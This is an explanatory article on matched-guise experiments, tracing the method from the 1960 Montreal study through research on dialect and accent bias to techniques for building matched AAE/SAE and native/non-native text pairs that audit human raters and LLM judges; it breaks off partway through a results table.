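# Matched-guise experiments for auditing bias in human raters and LLM judges

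## The experiment and the raters it tests

In a matched-guise experiment, raters judge versions of the same content that differ only in a social marker, which is a feature of language that people associate with a social group, such as dialect, accent or non-native phrasing. Each version is called a guise, and experimenters don't tell the raters that the guises share the same content. Psychologists in Montreal devised the method around 1960 to study how listeners react to French and English voices. Researchers now also use it to test large language models that grade essays or rank job candidates, and they can use it to test the people whose labels train such models.

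A sentence in a student's essay might read "My sister be working nights, so she don't never eat dinner with us" in African American English (AAE), and "My sister is usually working nights, so she never eats dinner with us" in Standardized American English (SAE). Both versions report the same facts. The uninflected *be* marks a habit, for which SAE needs an adverb such as *usually*, and the doubled negative is ordinary AAE grammar for a single negation. If a teacher gave the essay a 5 in SAE and a 4 in AAE, the student may have lost the point for ignoring an instruction to write in SAE. If the assignment called only for a sound argument, the marks would suggest that the student lost the point for dialect. A single pair of marks cannot establish this, however, since the same teacher might give the same essay a 4 on Monday and a 5 on Friday. The experiment tests whether the difference recurs.

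### The Montreal experiment

Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum published the original study, *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages*, in 1960. Its Montreal setting mattered because the city's English-speaking minority held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs, while French speakers had to learn English to get ahead (Kircher, 2014, *Thirty Years After Bill 101*).

The psychologists began with a passage of French philosophical prose, about two and a half minutes long, and a fluent English translation. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions. Two more men recorded one version each, as practice for the listeners and to fill out the series. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* reprints the procedure, in which the ten recordings alternated between French and English, with the two filler voices first and the longest possible interval between each bilingual speaker's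 two guises. The experimenters told the listeners that they would hear ten men read the same passage, five in each language. They presented the exercise as a study of how much a voice shapes people's judgment of a speaker, as when they hear a stranger on the telephone or the radio.

Listeners rated every voice on fourteen traits, and the analysis used only the ratings of the four bilinguals. Garrett (2012), in *Matched and verbal guise research in more contexts*, lists intelligence, leadership, ambition, dependability, kindness, religiousness, good looks and height among the traits. Each had a six-point scale from "very little" to "very much". Height is a useful trait to include because a man's actual height doesn't change with the language he speaks.

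The listeners were 130 Montrealers with an average age of 18.5, and the data are from 1958 and 1959. The English-speaking group rated the English voices more favourably on most traits. Surprisingly, so did the French-speaking group. In a follow-up thesis at McGill University, *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices*, Preston (1963) lists ten traits on which the French-speaking listeners rated the English guises higher: height, good looks, leadership, intelligence, self-confidence, dependability, ambition, sociability, character and likeability. They favoured the French guises on religiousness and kindness, according to a course handout by the linguist Schiffman. Lambert and colleagues took the overall pattern to reflect stereotypes held by the whole community, including the French speakers they disfavoured.

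The two groups of listeners differed in more than language. All were college students, but the English-speaking group included both sexes and the French-speaking group only men. The English speakers received their instructions from two of the psychologists, whom they knew. The French speakers received theirs from a priest connected with their college and from Lambert, who spoke fluent French with a noticeable English accent, so some may have rated the English voices kindly out of politeness to him. The recordings were also uneven, since one of the four men used Parisian French and another the French of the "bush", while all four sounded middle-class in English. A listener could therefore have marked down a rural or working-class voice without holding any view about French itself.

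Preston tried to fix these faults. He recorded eight bilinguals, four men and four women, with educated speech in both languages. Half spoke Canadian French and half the French of France. He divided the sessions between an English-speaking and a French Canadian experimenter and saw no difference between the ratings each collected, though the numbers were small. This time, French-speaking men from the same college as the first study's raters rated the male Canadian French speakers higher in their English guises than in their French ones on only four traits: height, intelligence, leadership and character. Preston took this as a sign of French Canadians' growing confidence. The better-matched recordings could also explain some of the change, and comparing the two studies cannot separate the explanations.

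Students also don't represent a city's whole population. Laur (2016), in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*, used a 2004 matched-guise study with a representative sample of Montreal's population to estimate how much a listener's own language group accounted for the ratings. She revised some of the earlier interpretations as a result.

### Why the listeners do not know

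In *Toward a Century of Language Attitudes Research*, Dragojevic, Fasoli and colleagues class the matched-guise technique as an indirect approach to studying attitudes. A direct approach asks people what they think of a language or its speakers. Preston argued that people asked directly see at once what the researcher is after and may suppress opinions that violate local norms.

He had some evidence that the two approaches produce different results. French Canadian students in Quebec City rated his recordings, then filled in similar sheets on how they thought most French Canadians would describe English and French Canadians of each sex. Among the male students, whose average age was about sixteen, the English guises were rated higher than the Canadian French ones for speakers of both sexes. On the direct sheets, French Canadian women were rated above English Canadian women, and French Canadian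 men above English Canadian men. The contrast is striking, but the comparison is imperfect because the direct sheets asked about the opinions of "most French Canadians", while the recordings drew out the students' own.

It is uncertain whether the disguise worked in 1960. Lambert and colleagues reported no sign that any listener had noticed the bilingual speakers, but Soukup points out that they offered no direct evidence, such as asking the listeners. She also doubts that the disguise is necessary. While piloting a study in Oman, she played recordings of a woman speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there, to the woman's own nephew. He recognised his aunt in both, but still rated her as much less educated and a little more likeable in Baluchi. Soukup acknowledges that this is an anecdote, but it does show that a difference in ratings doesn't prove the rater was fooled.

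### From two ratings to a gap

The arithmetic has hardly changed since Montreal. For each listener, speaker and trait, the researchers subtracted the rating of the French guise from the rating of the English guise. A listener who gave a man 5 for intelligence in English and 2 in French contributed a score of +3. The average of such scores is the gap:

Gap = average of [ Y(content, marker A) − Y(content, marker B) ]

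Here Y is the rating, and the average runs over all raters and pieces of content. In the essay example, marker A is SAE, marker B is AAE, and the teacher's pair of marks contributes +1. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, which in Montreal was the philosophical argument and, as far as possible, the man's voice. The remaining difference is the effect of the marker, provided that nothing else changed with it. Preston saw that this condition could fail even with a single speaker, because a bilingual's manner of speaking might shift with the language, so that he "actually 'sounds' less intelligent" in one of them. He therefore chose people who habitually used both languages in similar settings, and then assumed that this had solved the problem.

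Because the differences keep their sign, effects in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Two of Preston's male speakers, whom he labelled Cru and Rue, used the French of France in their French guise. English-speaking men found Cru more intelligent in English (t = 3.10, where a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance) and Rue more intelligent in French (t = −2.95). When Preston pooled the two speakers, these listeners showed no significant difference on intelligence. An average near zero can mean that the marker makes no difference or that it helps one speaker about as much as it hurts another, so each speaker's results must be examined separately.

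### Neighbouring methods

Several other designs also look for bias by comparing ratings, but they answer somewhat different questions. The closest is the verbal-guise experiment, in which different people supply the guises, each in the variety they habitually use. Researchers choose it when they cannot find one person who speaks both varieties convincingly. The drawback is that the speakers' voices also differ in other ways, and Preston's results suggest that these differences can strongly affect ratings. In all but one of his comparisons, he found almost twice as many significant differences between two speakers of the same type as between the two languages of the same speakers. With only one or two voices per variety, researchers could easily mistake the effect of a pleasant voice for that of a prestigious dialect. Written guises have the same problem if one person supplies the AAE text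 and another the SAE text.

In a name-only audit, the researcher sends out two copies of the same job application, one under a name common among Black Americans and one under a name common among white Americans, and counts the replies. The copies match almost perfectly because no one has to translate anything. But the audit tests only the reaction to the name. A rater may treat the two names alike and still mark down the grammar of a dialect. Similarly, an employer who deletes names before reading can still react to dialect, which runs through every sentence of a cover letter.

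An older experiment, which Schiffman recounts from a textbook by the sociolinguist Ralph Fasold, shows how strongly a label can affect ratings. Researchers filmed Black and white children speaking, and teachers who watched the tapes typically ranked the white children's speech higher. The researchers then swapped the soundtracks, so that each child appeared to speak with the voice of a child of the other race. The same viewers still gave higher rankings to the speech that appeared to come from white children.

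A correlational study takes existing ratings, such as the marks on ten thousand essays, and compares those given to texts with AAE features with those given to texts without them. The texts are authentic, the stakes were real, and the sample can be very large. But the two sets of essays come from different students, who may have attended different schools and written on different subjects. An analyst can adjust for these differences only if someone recorded them. A matched pair needs no adjustment for the quality of the argument, because both versions contain the same argument. However, the researcher has to write the second version, and someone has to check that it says the same thing as the first.

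### Who the raters are today

The Montreal listeners rated speakers' personalities, and their ratings had no consequences. Preston already wanted to know whether the same reactions would affect decisions. In a pilot study, two English Canadians recorded a defence lawyer's closing speech in a bank robbery case, once in their normal English and once with a French Canadian accent. Some high-school classes heard one version and some the other. When one speaker used the accent, students found the argument less convincing and thought the client more likely to be guilty. The other speaker's accent, which seems to have been lighter, made no difference. Two speakers are too few to support a general conclusion, but the design resembles a present-day audit because the students were asked about the case, and the accent should have been irrelevant to their answers.

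Teachers and peer reviewers are the most familiar raters of this kind. They judge the merits of an essay or a scientific paper through the writer's English.

Annotators, the people who label data, have less visible influence. To detect abusive comments, a company pays annotators to mark thousands of comments as abusive or harmless, then trains a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to reproduce their labels. If they mark harmless comments in AAE as abusive more often than the same comments in SAE, the classifier can learn that AAE features predict the label "abusive", even without information about who wrote each comment. Other annotators compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The chatbot can therefore learn the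 annotators' preference for one way of writing, even if nobody stated it as a goal.

An LLM judge is a large language model used as a rater. The user gives it a text and some instructions, perhaps with a marking scheme, and the model returns a score, a ranking or a decision. Developers use LLM judges to compare the answers of other models, often in place of human annotators, and schools and employers can use the same kind of model to assess essays and applications. An LLM judge is in one respect easier to test than a Montreal student, because it can't recognise a voice from an earlier guise if each guise goes into a fresh session with no stored memory of the others.

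### Why agreement is not enough

Close agreement between raters shows that they are consistent, but they may still share a bias. Agreement is nonetheless the usual check on their quality, as when two teachers mark the same essays independently or a developer compares an LLM judge's scores with those of human experts.

Suppose each rating is the sum of the content's merit, an adjustment that all raters make for the marker, and an error specific to the rater. When two raters score the same text, the merit and the shared adjustment cancel, so the difference between their scores contains only their errors. When one rater scores two guises of the same text, the merit cancels but the difference in adjustment remains, along with some error that averages out over many pairs. Two teachers who each take a point off every essay in AAE can therefore agree on every mark. The shared deduction may even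 raise the correlation between their marks, because it lowers both teachers' marks on the same essays.

It also distorts the testing of LLM judges. If the human experts deduct the point and a model does not, that model will appear less accurate than one that has learned to deduct it.

Recruiting raters from different groups helps expose bias only where the groups disagree. In Montreal, comparing the two groups of listeners would have shown that French speakers gave their own language higher ratings for kindness and religiousness. But French speakers also rated the English guises higher on intelligence, the trait closest to what a grader judges, so including them on a panel would not have revealed any disagreement on that trait. Dragojevic and colleagues find that in the wider literature, too, listeners from different groups tend to differ in how strongly they prefer the prestigious variety,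 but seldom in which variety they prefer.

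## What listeners and readers infer from language alone

### Status and solidarity

The French-speaking listeners in Montreal favoured the English voices on intelligence but the French ones on kindness. Splits like this recur so often that researchers sort the traits into groups. Status covers perceived competence and standing, such as intelligence, education and wealth. Solidarity covers perceived warmth, including friendliness, trustworthiness and whether the listener sees the speaker as part of the same group. Many studies add dynamism, which is how lively and enthusiastic the speaker seems.

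In *Language Attitudes*, Cargile (2017) reports that listeners almost everywhere rate speakers of a standard variety higher on status and dynamism, but that the results for warmth are mixed. In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations*, 60 American undergraduates heard men with standard British or standard American accents, each introduced as lower-class or middle-class. They rated the British speakers higher on status, even though they had been told each man's class, but lower on solidarity.

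Cargile favours an explanation called complementary stereotyping. People who don't want to appear prejudiced may make up for a low opinion of a group's competence by crediting its members with warmth, which makes the ranking look fair. If so, a good solidarity rating is no reason to take a poor status rating less seriously, because a teacher who finds a student likeable but slow will still give a low mark.

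Fuertes and colleagues (2012) estimated the size of these effects in *A meta-analysis of the effects of speakers' accents on interpersonal evaluations*, pooling 116 effects from 20 published studies that compared standard accents with foreign or minority ones. To compare ratings made on different scales, they used *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Speakers with standard accents had an advantage of *d* = 0.99 on status, 0.86 on dynamism and 0.52 on solidarity. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.99 places the average rating of a standard speaker above about 84% of the ratings of nonstandard speakers, and a *d* of 0.52 places it above about 70%.

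The solidarity figure is smaller but also favours the standard speakers, so the Montreal pattern, in which the less prestigious group at least seems kinder, is not typical. The averages may be somewhat too high, since studies that find no difference are harder to publish. In a later experiment with 670 participants, *Oh, I like Your Accent* (Acheme and Cionea, 2022) again found that accent affected all three dimensions.

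Solidarity ratings can also depend on how researchers ask for them. In 2007 Kircher gave 147 Montreal students both a questionnaire and a matched-guise test. The students still gave English considerably more status than French, thirty years after Bill 101 made French the normal language of work and government in Quebec. On solidarity, they seemed to recognise that they were supposed to feel attached to French, but privately they felt warmer towards English.

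The two groups of listeners in 1960 differed in more than their mother tongue, so mother tongue may not be what explains such preferences. For her 2004 article, subtitled "Does mother tongue really matter?", Laur sampled several language groups and used multivariate analysis, which estimates the influence of one characteristic while holding others constant. She revised the earlier interpretations based on that analysis.

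Roessel and Schoel (2019) point out in *Shedding new light* that non-native listeners also mark down non-native accents, including their own group's. Similarly, Schulte and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of job interviews that applicants with nonstandard speech were at no less of a disadvantage when the interviewer also spoke a nonstandard variety, according to Freie Universität Berlin's summary, *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*.

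### Landlords, alibis and verdicts

A low rating on a questionnaire has no consequences for the speaker. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) tested whether dialect also affects access to housing. Baugh, a linguist, had trouble renting an apartment near San Francisco himself. He grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans.

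He telephoned landlords who had advertised in local newspapers. He called each landlord once in each guise, in random order and at least half an hour apart, giving a different name and return number each time. He opened every call with "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." The table shows the percentage of calls that led to an appointment, next to the white share of each area's population in the 1990 census.

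| Area | White population | SAE | AAE | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

The SAE guise did about equally well everywhere, while the AAE guise did worse as the white share of the population rose. SAE had an advantage of 41 percentage points in Woodside, but AAE had an advantage of 22 points in East Palo Alto. Calling only one of these places would have given a researcher a very misleading picture of the region. The table covers only five areas, which differ in rents as well as in racial make-up, so we cannot tell from it exactly what made landlords behave differently.

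Baugh knew which guise he was using, so he could have unintentionally exaggerated the nonstandard ones. To check, the researchers mixed recordings of his three guises with recordings of other people and asked 421 Stanford students to identify each speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. The students correctly identified his AAE guise 84% of the time, his SAE guise 86% and his Chicano English guise 91%. They identified the other speakers at similar rates, and guessing would have been correct about 17% of the time.

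The researchers then cut the recordings down to the word "hello", about four tenths of a second long. Fifty white students in Delaware named the right dialect 72% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between dialects, although people often cite the average as proof that one word reveals a speaker's dialect. In the counts that Purnell and colleagues report, listeners recognised 88% of the SAE hellos and 80% of the Chicano English ones, but only 46% of those in AAE. They mistook 42% of the AAE hellos for SAE. The researchers suggest that Baugh's Chicano English may have secured the fewest appointments in four of the five areas because it was easier to recognise than his AAE. A gap between guises therefore depends on how recognisable the marker is, as well as on what the rater thinks of the group.

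King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022), in *Dialect on Trial*, studied this question in criminal justice. A 32-year-old African American professor from California recorded a two-minute account of his weekend that the researchers had written to resemble an alibi. King's (2024) workshop presentation, *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety*, shows how little the wording differed. In SAE the man woke up "around" nine and later "went to the grocery store", while in AAE he woke up "'round" nine and "had went" there. *Had went* is a regular way of narrating a past event in AAE, but a listener who knows only SAE will probably hear it as a mistake.

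The researchers randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to hear one version and told them nothing about the speaker. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think he was Black, less educated and involved in a gang. Ratings of his class, credibility and trustworthiness did not differ between the guises, but with only about 58 listeners per guise, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

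Even when the professor spoke SAE, most participants took him to be a Black man from a lower- or working-class background without a college degree. Listeners could evidently infer his race from his voice in both guises, so the experiment measured the added effect of AAE grammar and pronunciation. In a later version, the researchers told half of the listeners that the recording was an alibi. This time AAE also lowered ratings of the speaker's character and social class, and raised ratings of his propensity for crime.

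It is less clear whether such impressions change verdicts. King and Rickford (2023), in *Language on Trial*, cite a 2019 mock-jury study by Kurinec and Weaver as evidence that AAE leads to more guilty verdicts. The study found an indirect link, in which jurors who heard AAE thought the speaker less professional and less educated, and those with a worse overall opinion of the speaker were more likely to convict. But when the evidence favoured the prosecution, jurors found the defendant who spoke SAE less credible and were more likely to convict him. Kurinec and Weaver suggest that people may be harder on an offender who seems to belong to their own group. Since a gap in perceived education does not reliably predict decisions, an auditor interested in decisions needs to measure them directly.

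### Errors in written messages

Most annotators and LLM judges work with text, which has no voice or accent. Readers still infer things about the writer, correctly or not, from spelling, grammar and tone. Vignovic and Thompson (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Cross-Cultural Collaboration*, studied two ways an email can depart from what its reader expects. Some emails contained spelling and grammar errors. Others were short and lacked the usual conversational touches, so a reader may find them rude.

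Readers formed a worse impression of people who made language errors. They judged the errors less harshly when they knew the sender came from another culture, presumably because they now had an explanation other than carelessness or low ability. Knowing this did not make them judge the senders of curt emails less harshly. Knowing a writer's background can thus reduce a penalty for language, but only if readers see that the background explains the problem. People readily accept that a foreigner may misspell a word, but they may not realise that norms of politeness also differ.

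The errors in Boland and Queen's *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email* (2016) were much less tied to any social group. Eighty-three participants read replies to an advertisement for a housemate. Some replies had no errors, some had typing errors such as *teh* for *the*, and some had mix-ups between words that sound alike, such as *to* and *too*. Participants rated the writer of each reply on ten items, and both kinds of error lowered the ratings.

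The penalty varied with the readers' personalities but not with their age, education or leisure reading. More extraverted readers tended to overlook the errors. Less agreeable readers reacted more strongly to the confused words, and more conscientious readers to the typing errors. Two annotators with the same background and instructions may therefore penalise the same message differently.

Neither experiment tests dialect. A typing error is at least weak evidence that the writer did not proofread, and someone choosing a housemate may reasonably care about that. *Had went* in AAE is not evidence of carelessness, since the writer is following a rule, but a reader who doesn't know the rule may treat it as a mistake too.

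### Stereotypes and the fluency principle

Researchers have two main explanations for why a person's language affects how others judge them. In the older one, the listener uses the dialect or accent to place the speaker in a social group, then applies stereotypes about that group to the speaker. For example, a listener who associates African American English with poor schooling will conclude that the speaker is poorly educated. In this account, what the speaker says hardly matters once the listener has identified the group.

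According to the other explanation, the fluency principle, unfamiliar speech or text takes more effort to process. This effort is mildly unpleasant, and the listener or reader mistakes the feeling for a reaction to the person. They can then give a low rating without holding any particular belief about the speaker's group.

The explanations make different predictions when something other than group membership makes speech hard to follow. In *I Don't Like You Because You're Hard to Understand* (Dragojevic and Giles, 2016), listeners heard a story in a standard American or a Punjabi accent, with or without background noise. The noise carried no information about who the speaker was, but it made the speech harder to process, worsened listeners' mood and lowered their ratings of the speaker.

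*The Fluency Principle* (Dragojevic, Giles, Beck and Tatum, 2017) compared mild and heavy versions of the same foreign accent, Punjabi in one experiment and Mandarin in another. Listeners rated the speaker with the heavier accent lower in status but not in solidarity. They also had more difficulty processing that speaker's speech and considered the speaker more typical of the group. Of these two differences, only the difficulty of processing accounted for the lower status ratings.

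That analysis has a weakness because it relies on listeners' own reports of how hard the speech was to process. A listener who already has a low opinion of a speaker may report more difficulty for that reason. The noise experiment is stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled the noise.

Some of the difficulty with AAE is real. Jones and colleagues (2019) asked 27 Philadelphia court reporters to transcribe and paraphrase recordings of everyday AAE. King and Rickford report that all of them were certified as at least 95% accurate, yet they transcribed only 59.5% of the utterances correctly and paraphrased only 33% correctly. In a separate case, a police transcript rendered "I'm fitna be admitted" (I'm about to be admitted) as "I'm fit to be admitted". A rater who misreads a sentence in this way is no longer judging the same content, even if the two versions were carefully written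 to be equivalent.

Hiring studies provide the best evidence that effort is not the whole explanation. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, a meta-analysis of 139 effects with 4,576 participants, found that candidates with standard accents were rated more hireable than those with nonstandard ones (*d* = 0.47). The advantage was larger for jobs that demand a lot of communication, as one would expect if employers worry that candidates won't be understood. But it did not vary significantly with how comprehensible the candidates were, whereas it did vary with the social status people attached to them. It was especially large for women and when the nonstandard accent was foreign.

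The ratings of the British speakers mentioned earlier are also hard to explain by effort alone. American students presumably found a British accent less familiar than their own, yet gave it higher status. Most likely, both processes operate, in proportions that depend on the marker and the listener. King and Rickford leave open how much of the poor comprehension of accented speech is genuine misunderstanding and how much is bias.

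### The same speech with a different speaker

One way to separate the two is to reverse the matched-guise experiment by keeping the speech fixed and changing only who appears to be speaking. The film experiment with swapped soundtracks used a similar method. In *Nonlanguage Factors Affecting Undergraduates' Judgments of Nonnative English-Speaking Teaching Assistants*, Rubin (1992) played American undergraduates a short lecture recorded by a native English speaker. While they listened, some saw a photograph of a white woman and others saw one of an Asian woman, and both groups took the woman pictured to be the lecturer.

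Students who saw the Asian woman reported more of a foreign accent, although the recording was the same. They also did worse on a comprehension test that asked them to fill in words missing from a transcript. The test result matters more because it is harder to explain as politeness or prejudice in answering a questionnaire. These students seem to have taken in less of the lecture.

Kang and Rubin (2009) named the effect *reverse linguistic stereotyping*. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, listeners infer a speaker's group from the speech, whereas in the reverse case they judge the speech by the group they believe the speaker belongs to. Kang and Rubin adapted the procedure to measure individual listeners by comparing each person's ratings of the same voice when it was paired with a white face and with an East Asian one. The effect was much stronger in some listeners than in others, so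 a panel's average can hide highly susceptible raters.

These results complicate the fluency principle. The sound was identical, so any extra difficulty must have come from the listener's expectations. Difficulty, whether reported or real, is therefore not proof that the speech itself was hard to follow. Stereotypes and effort may also work in sequence. Believing that a speaker is foreign may make the speech harder to process, and that difficulty may then lower the rating.

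Later experiments have not all found the same pattern. Seeing an East Asian face did not affect how well German listeners recognised native German speech, but it helped teenagers and older adults, though not younger adults, recognise Korean-accented German. That result fits the explanation that a face helps or hinders listeners depending on whether it prepares them for the accent they hear. Rubin's students may have had trouble partly because they expected an accent that the speaker did not have.

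Researchers can also apply the reverse design to grammar. In *Race-relevant cues influence the processing of linguistic variation*, Beyer, Renirie and Andresen (2024) asked speakers of SAE to rate the plausibility of sentences that made sense in both dialects, in neither, or only in AAE. They varied the cues to race across three experiments, the first of which presented the sentences in writing to 72 people. The cues affected how participants processed the sentences. A reader's judgment of an AAE sentence can therefore depend on who the reader thinks wrote it, and a name or photograph beside a text may widen or narrow the gap that its wording produces.

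## Writing two versions with the same content

Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can easily change its tone, length or meaning, and any of these changes can affect the ratings. Researchers produce pairs in several ways, each of which controls some of these changes better than others.

### Speakers, translators and native rewriters

Preston, Baugh and the Montreal psychologists used the same speaker for both guises, which keeps age, sex and most of the voice constant, though not necessarily the speaker's manner. Few people sound convincing in both varieties, so these studies usually use only a handful of voices.

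Written guises remove the voice, but someone has to write the second version. The closest equivalent to a bilingual speaker is a writer fluent in both varieties. Collections produced by such writers tend to be small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) mentions one with 346 AAE texts, for which AAE speakers wrote the counterparts.

Later studies of language models have repeatedly used a larger set of 2,019 pairs, which Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) created for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They started with a collection of tweets in which likely AAE had been identified using census data on where each tweet came from. They kept tweets of at least 15 words that a statistical model assigned to AAE with at least 99.9% probability, and removed hashtags and emoji. US-based workers hired through Amazon Mechanical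 Turk, an online marketplace, then translated the tweets into SAE. The tweets average 21 words in AAE and 22 in SAE.

Workers had to change more than the dialect. Their instructions described SAE as the language of formal settings such as professional communication, and told them to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations such as *lol* and delete emoticons. In the sample translation, "the hubby" who is "out kickin it" becomes "my husband is celebrating", although *hubby* is not specific to AAE. The translation also drops the sad face at the end of the tweet, which showed how the writer felt. Groenwold and colleagues describe the pairs as differing only in syntax and dialect-specific vocabulary, but many of them must also differ in formality, so a rater who prefers the SAE version may simply prefer formal writing.

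The researchers selected workers by location and approval record, and acknowledged that people who don't speak AAE often misunderstand it. They therefore asked AAE speakers to check 156 pairs. Native speakers judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 90% of the pairs, and people who switch between the two varieties put the figure at 95%. If the lower figure held for the whole set, about 200 pairs would differ in meaning.

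The translations also sound less natural. When people compared the last five words of each version and chose which a machine had more likely written, 48% chose the SAE version and 31% the AAE one. This is unsurprising, since the AAE versions are spontaneous tweets and the SAE versions are paid translations. But every translation ran from AAE to SAE, so any effect of translation is mixed with the effect of dialect. Translating some SAE tweets into AAE would help to separate the two effects.

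For non-native writing, researchers can start from texts written by learners, so that the non-native features are authentic. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter or more time, or declined a request. Native Japanese writers had rewritten the emails, giving 145 complete pairs. The learners' first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish, so these features also vary.

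The native versions are harder to control. Someone who corrects the grammar of a request may also make it more polite or clarify its purpose. Orita and colleagues warn that subtle differences in register (the level of formality) may remain. A rater who prefers the native version may then be responding partly to its politeness, which is arguably relevant when judging a request for a favour.

### Matched pairs or natural texts

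Researchers can avoid translation by comparing texts that different people wrote independently in each variety. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models on both matched and unmatched texts. The matched texts were the 2,019 pairs from Groenwold and colleagues, and the unmatched texts were a random sample of 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets. They compare using matched texts to having one speaker record every guise, which gives more control, and using unmatched texts to having several speakers, which is more natural.

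They argue for including unmatched texts because dialect correlates with other features, such as topic. If a model reacts badly to topics that AAE speakers often write about, it will disadvantage them in practice, and a test with matched pairs will miss this. But as in a correlational study of essay marks, a gap between unmatched texts may come entirely from their topics rather than from dialect.

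The two tests gave broadly consistent results, and this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The matched pairs rule out topic as the cause of a gap, and the unmatched sets rule out the formality of the translations because both consist of ordinary tweets.

### Dialect by rule

A rule-based converter changes a text's grammar automatically. For *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) wrote 189 rules covering 50 English dialects, using a database where linguists record each variety's grammatical features and how common they are. The program parses each sentence to find structures the rules can change. One rule produces a Colloquial Singapore English passive by putting *give* and the person who performs the action before the bare verb, so "The boy was scolded by his teacher" becomes "The boy give his teacher scold". The program always applies features that are obligatory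 in a dialect, and applies less common ones with a probability of 60% or 30%.

The researcher knows exactly what has changed and can switch off one rule at a time to see which feature changes the ratings. Individual rules are also fairly reliable. Seventy-two annotators checked sentences in their own dialects, and of the 92 rules with enough judgments to evaluate, 55 were right every time and the rest were right at least 81% of the time.

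But errors add up when a sentence has several changes. If each change is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a sentence with eight changes is entirely right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Annotators accepted 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features to insert. The evidence for AAE is particularly limited, since only one of the annotators spoke the urban variety that the program imitates.

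The rules also don't change vocabulary, and they may insert grammatical features more densely than people do. BERT, an older language model, scored 77.2 out of 100 on reading-comprehension questions in SAE, 72.3 on Indian English versions that speakers had corrected, and 70.8 on the program's own versions, which therefore slightly exaggerated the difficulty. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, by contrast, cites evidence that synthetic AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. Both could be true, since a text can have too much dialect grammar and too little dialect vocabulary. Researchers therefore can't assume that synthetic guises always overstate or always understate a dialect's effects.

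When the set of texts is small, people can apply the features by hand. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 15 introductions and 20 messages, each written in both SAE and AAE with a documented list of features. These 35 pairs are few enough to check word by word, but all 144,402 model responses in the experiment concern them, so an oddity in a few pairs could affect the overall result.

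### Rewriting by a language model

An LLM can rewrite thousands of texts cheaply, and it changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. If the final AAE text means the same as the original, the SAE version probably does too.

This check can miss errors that cancel out. In AAE, "She been married", with stress on *been*, means that she married long ago and still is married. A model might translate it as "She has been married", which could mean that the marriage is over, and then translate that back into "She been married". The result matches the original even though the SAE version lost the original meaning.

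Three native AAE speakers also checked 2,000 examples. The 91.3% reported for equivalence of meaning is how often all three gave the same answer, not the share of translations they approved.

Text translated into AAE may also sound inauthentic. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native AAE speakers rated the realism of one LLM converter's output at 7.97 out of 10 and an earlier converter's at 7.62. These scores compare the two converters with each other, but not with text written by AAE speakers.

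In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) compared African American English (AAE) produced by language models with human language. They recruited 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interviews and tweets, without telling them whether a person or a model had produced each one. The annotators found the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. But when they rated how much the text contained AAE features, on a scale from −2 to 2, GPT's text averaged 1.18 and the human text 0.18. The model seems to have used more dialect than people normally do. That could inflate the gap between the two versions' ratings, because Hofmann and colleagues found that language models stereotype the writer more strongly when a text contains more AAE features.

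### Rewriting research papers

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) controlled an LLM's rewriting in much more detail for *Style over Substance?*, a study of LLM judges as peer reviewers. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: in native or non-native English, and with high or low confidence.

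Simply asking a model to write like a non-native speaker risks a caricature, so the researchers based their instructions on linguistic studies of academic writing. For the non-native version, they told the model to use a somewhat narrower vocabulary, repeat the same conventional phrases and vary its sentence structure less. They ruled out spelling mistakes, obvious grammatical errors and unnatural word order, so a judge can't justify a lower score by pointing to mistakes. This also makes the test mild, and its results may not hold for papers whose English contains errors.

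The instructions for varying confidence focused on hedges, such as *may* and *suggests*, and boosters, such as *clearly* and *demonstrates*. In every version, Claude had to keep all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms, and stay close to the original length. It saw only one section at a time, so it could not bring in material from the rest of the paper.

The researchers then measured style and content. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that a model produces to represent each passage's meaning, with a maximum score of 1. AlignScore uses another model to estimate whether two texts are factually consistent.

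| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Embedding similarity | AlignScore | Sentences unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 | – | – | – |
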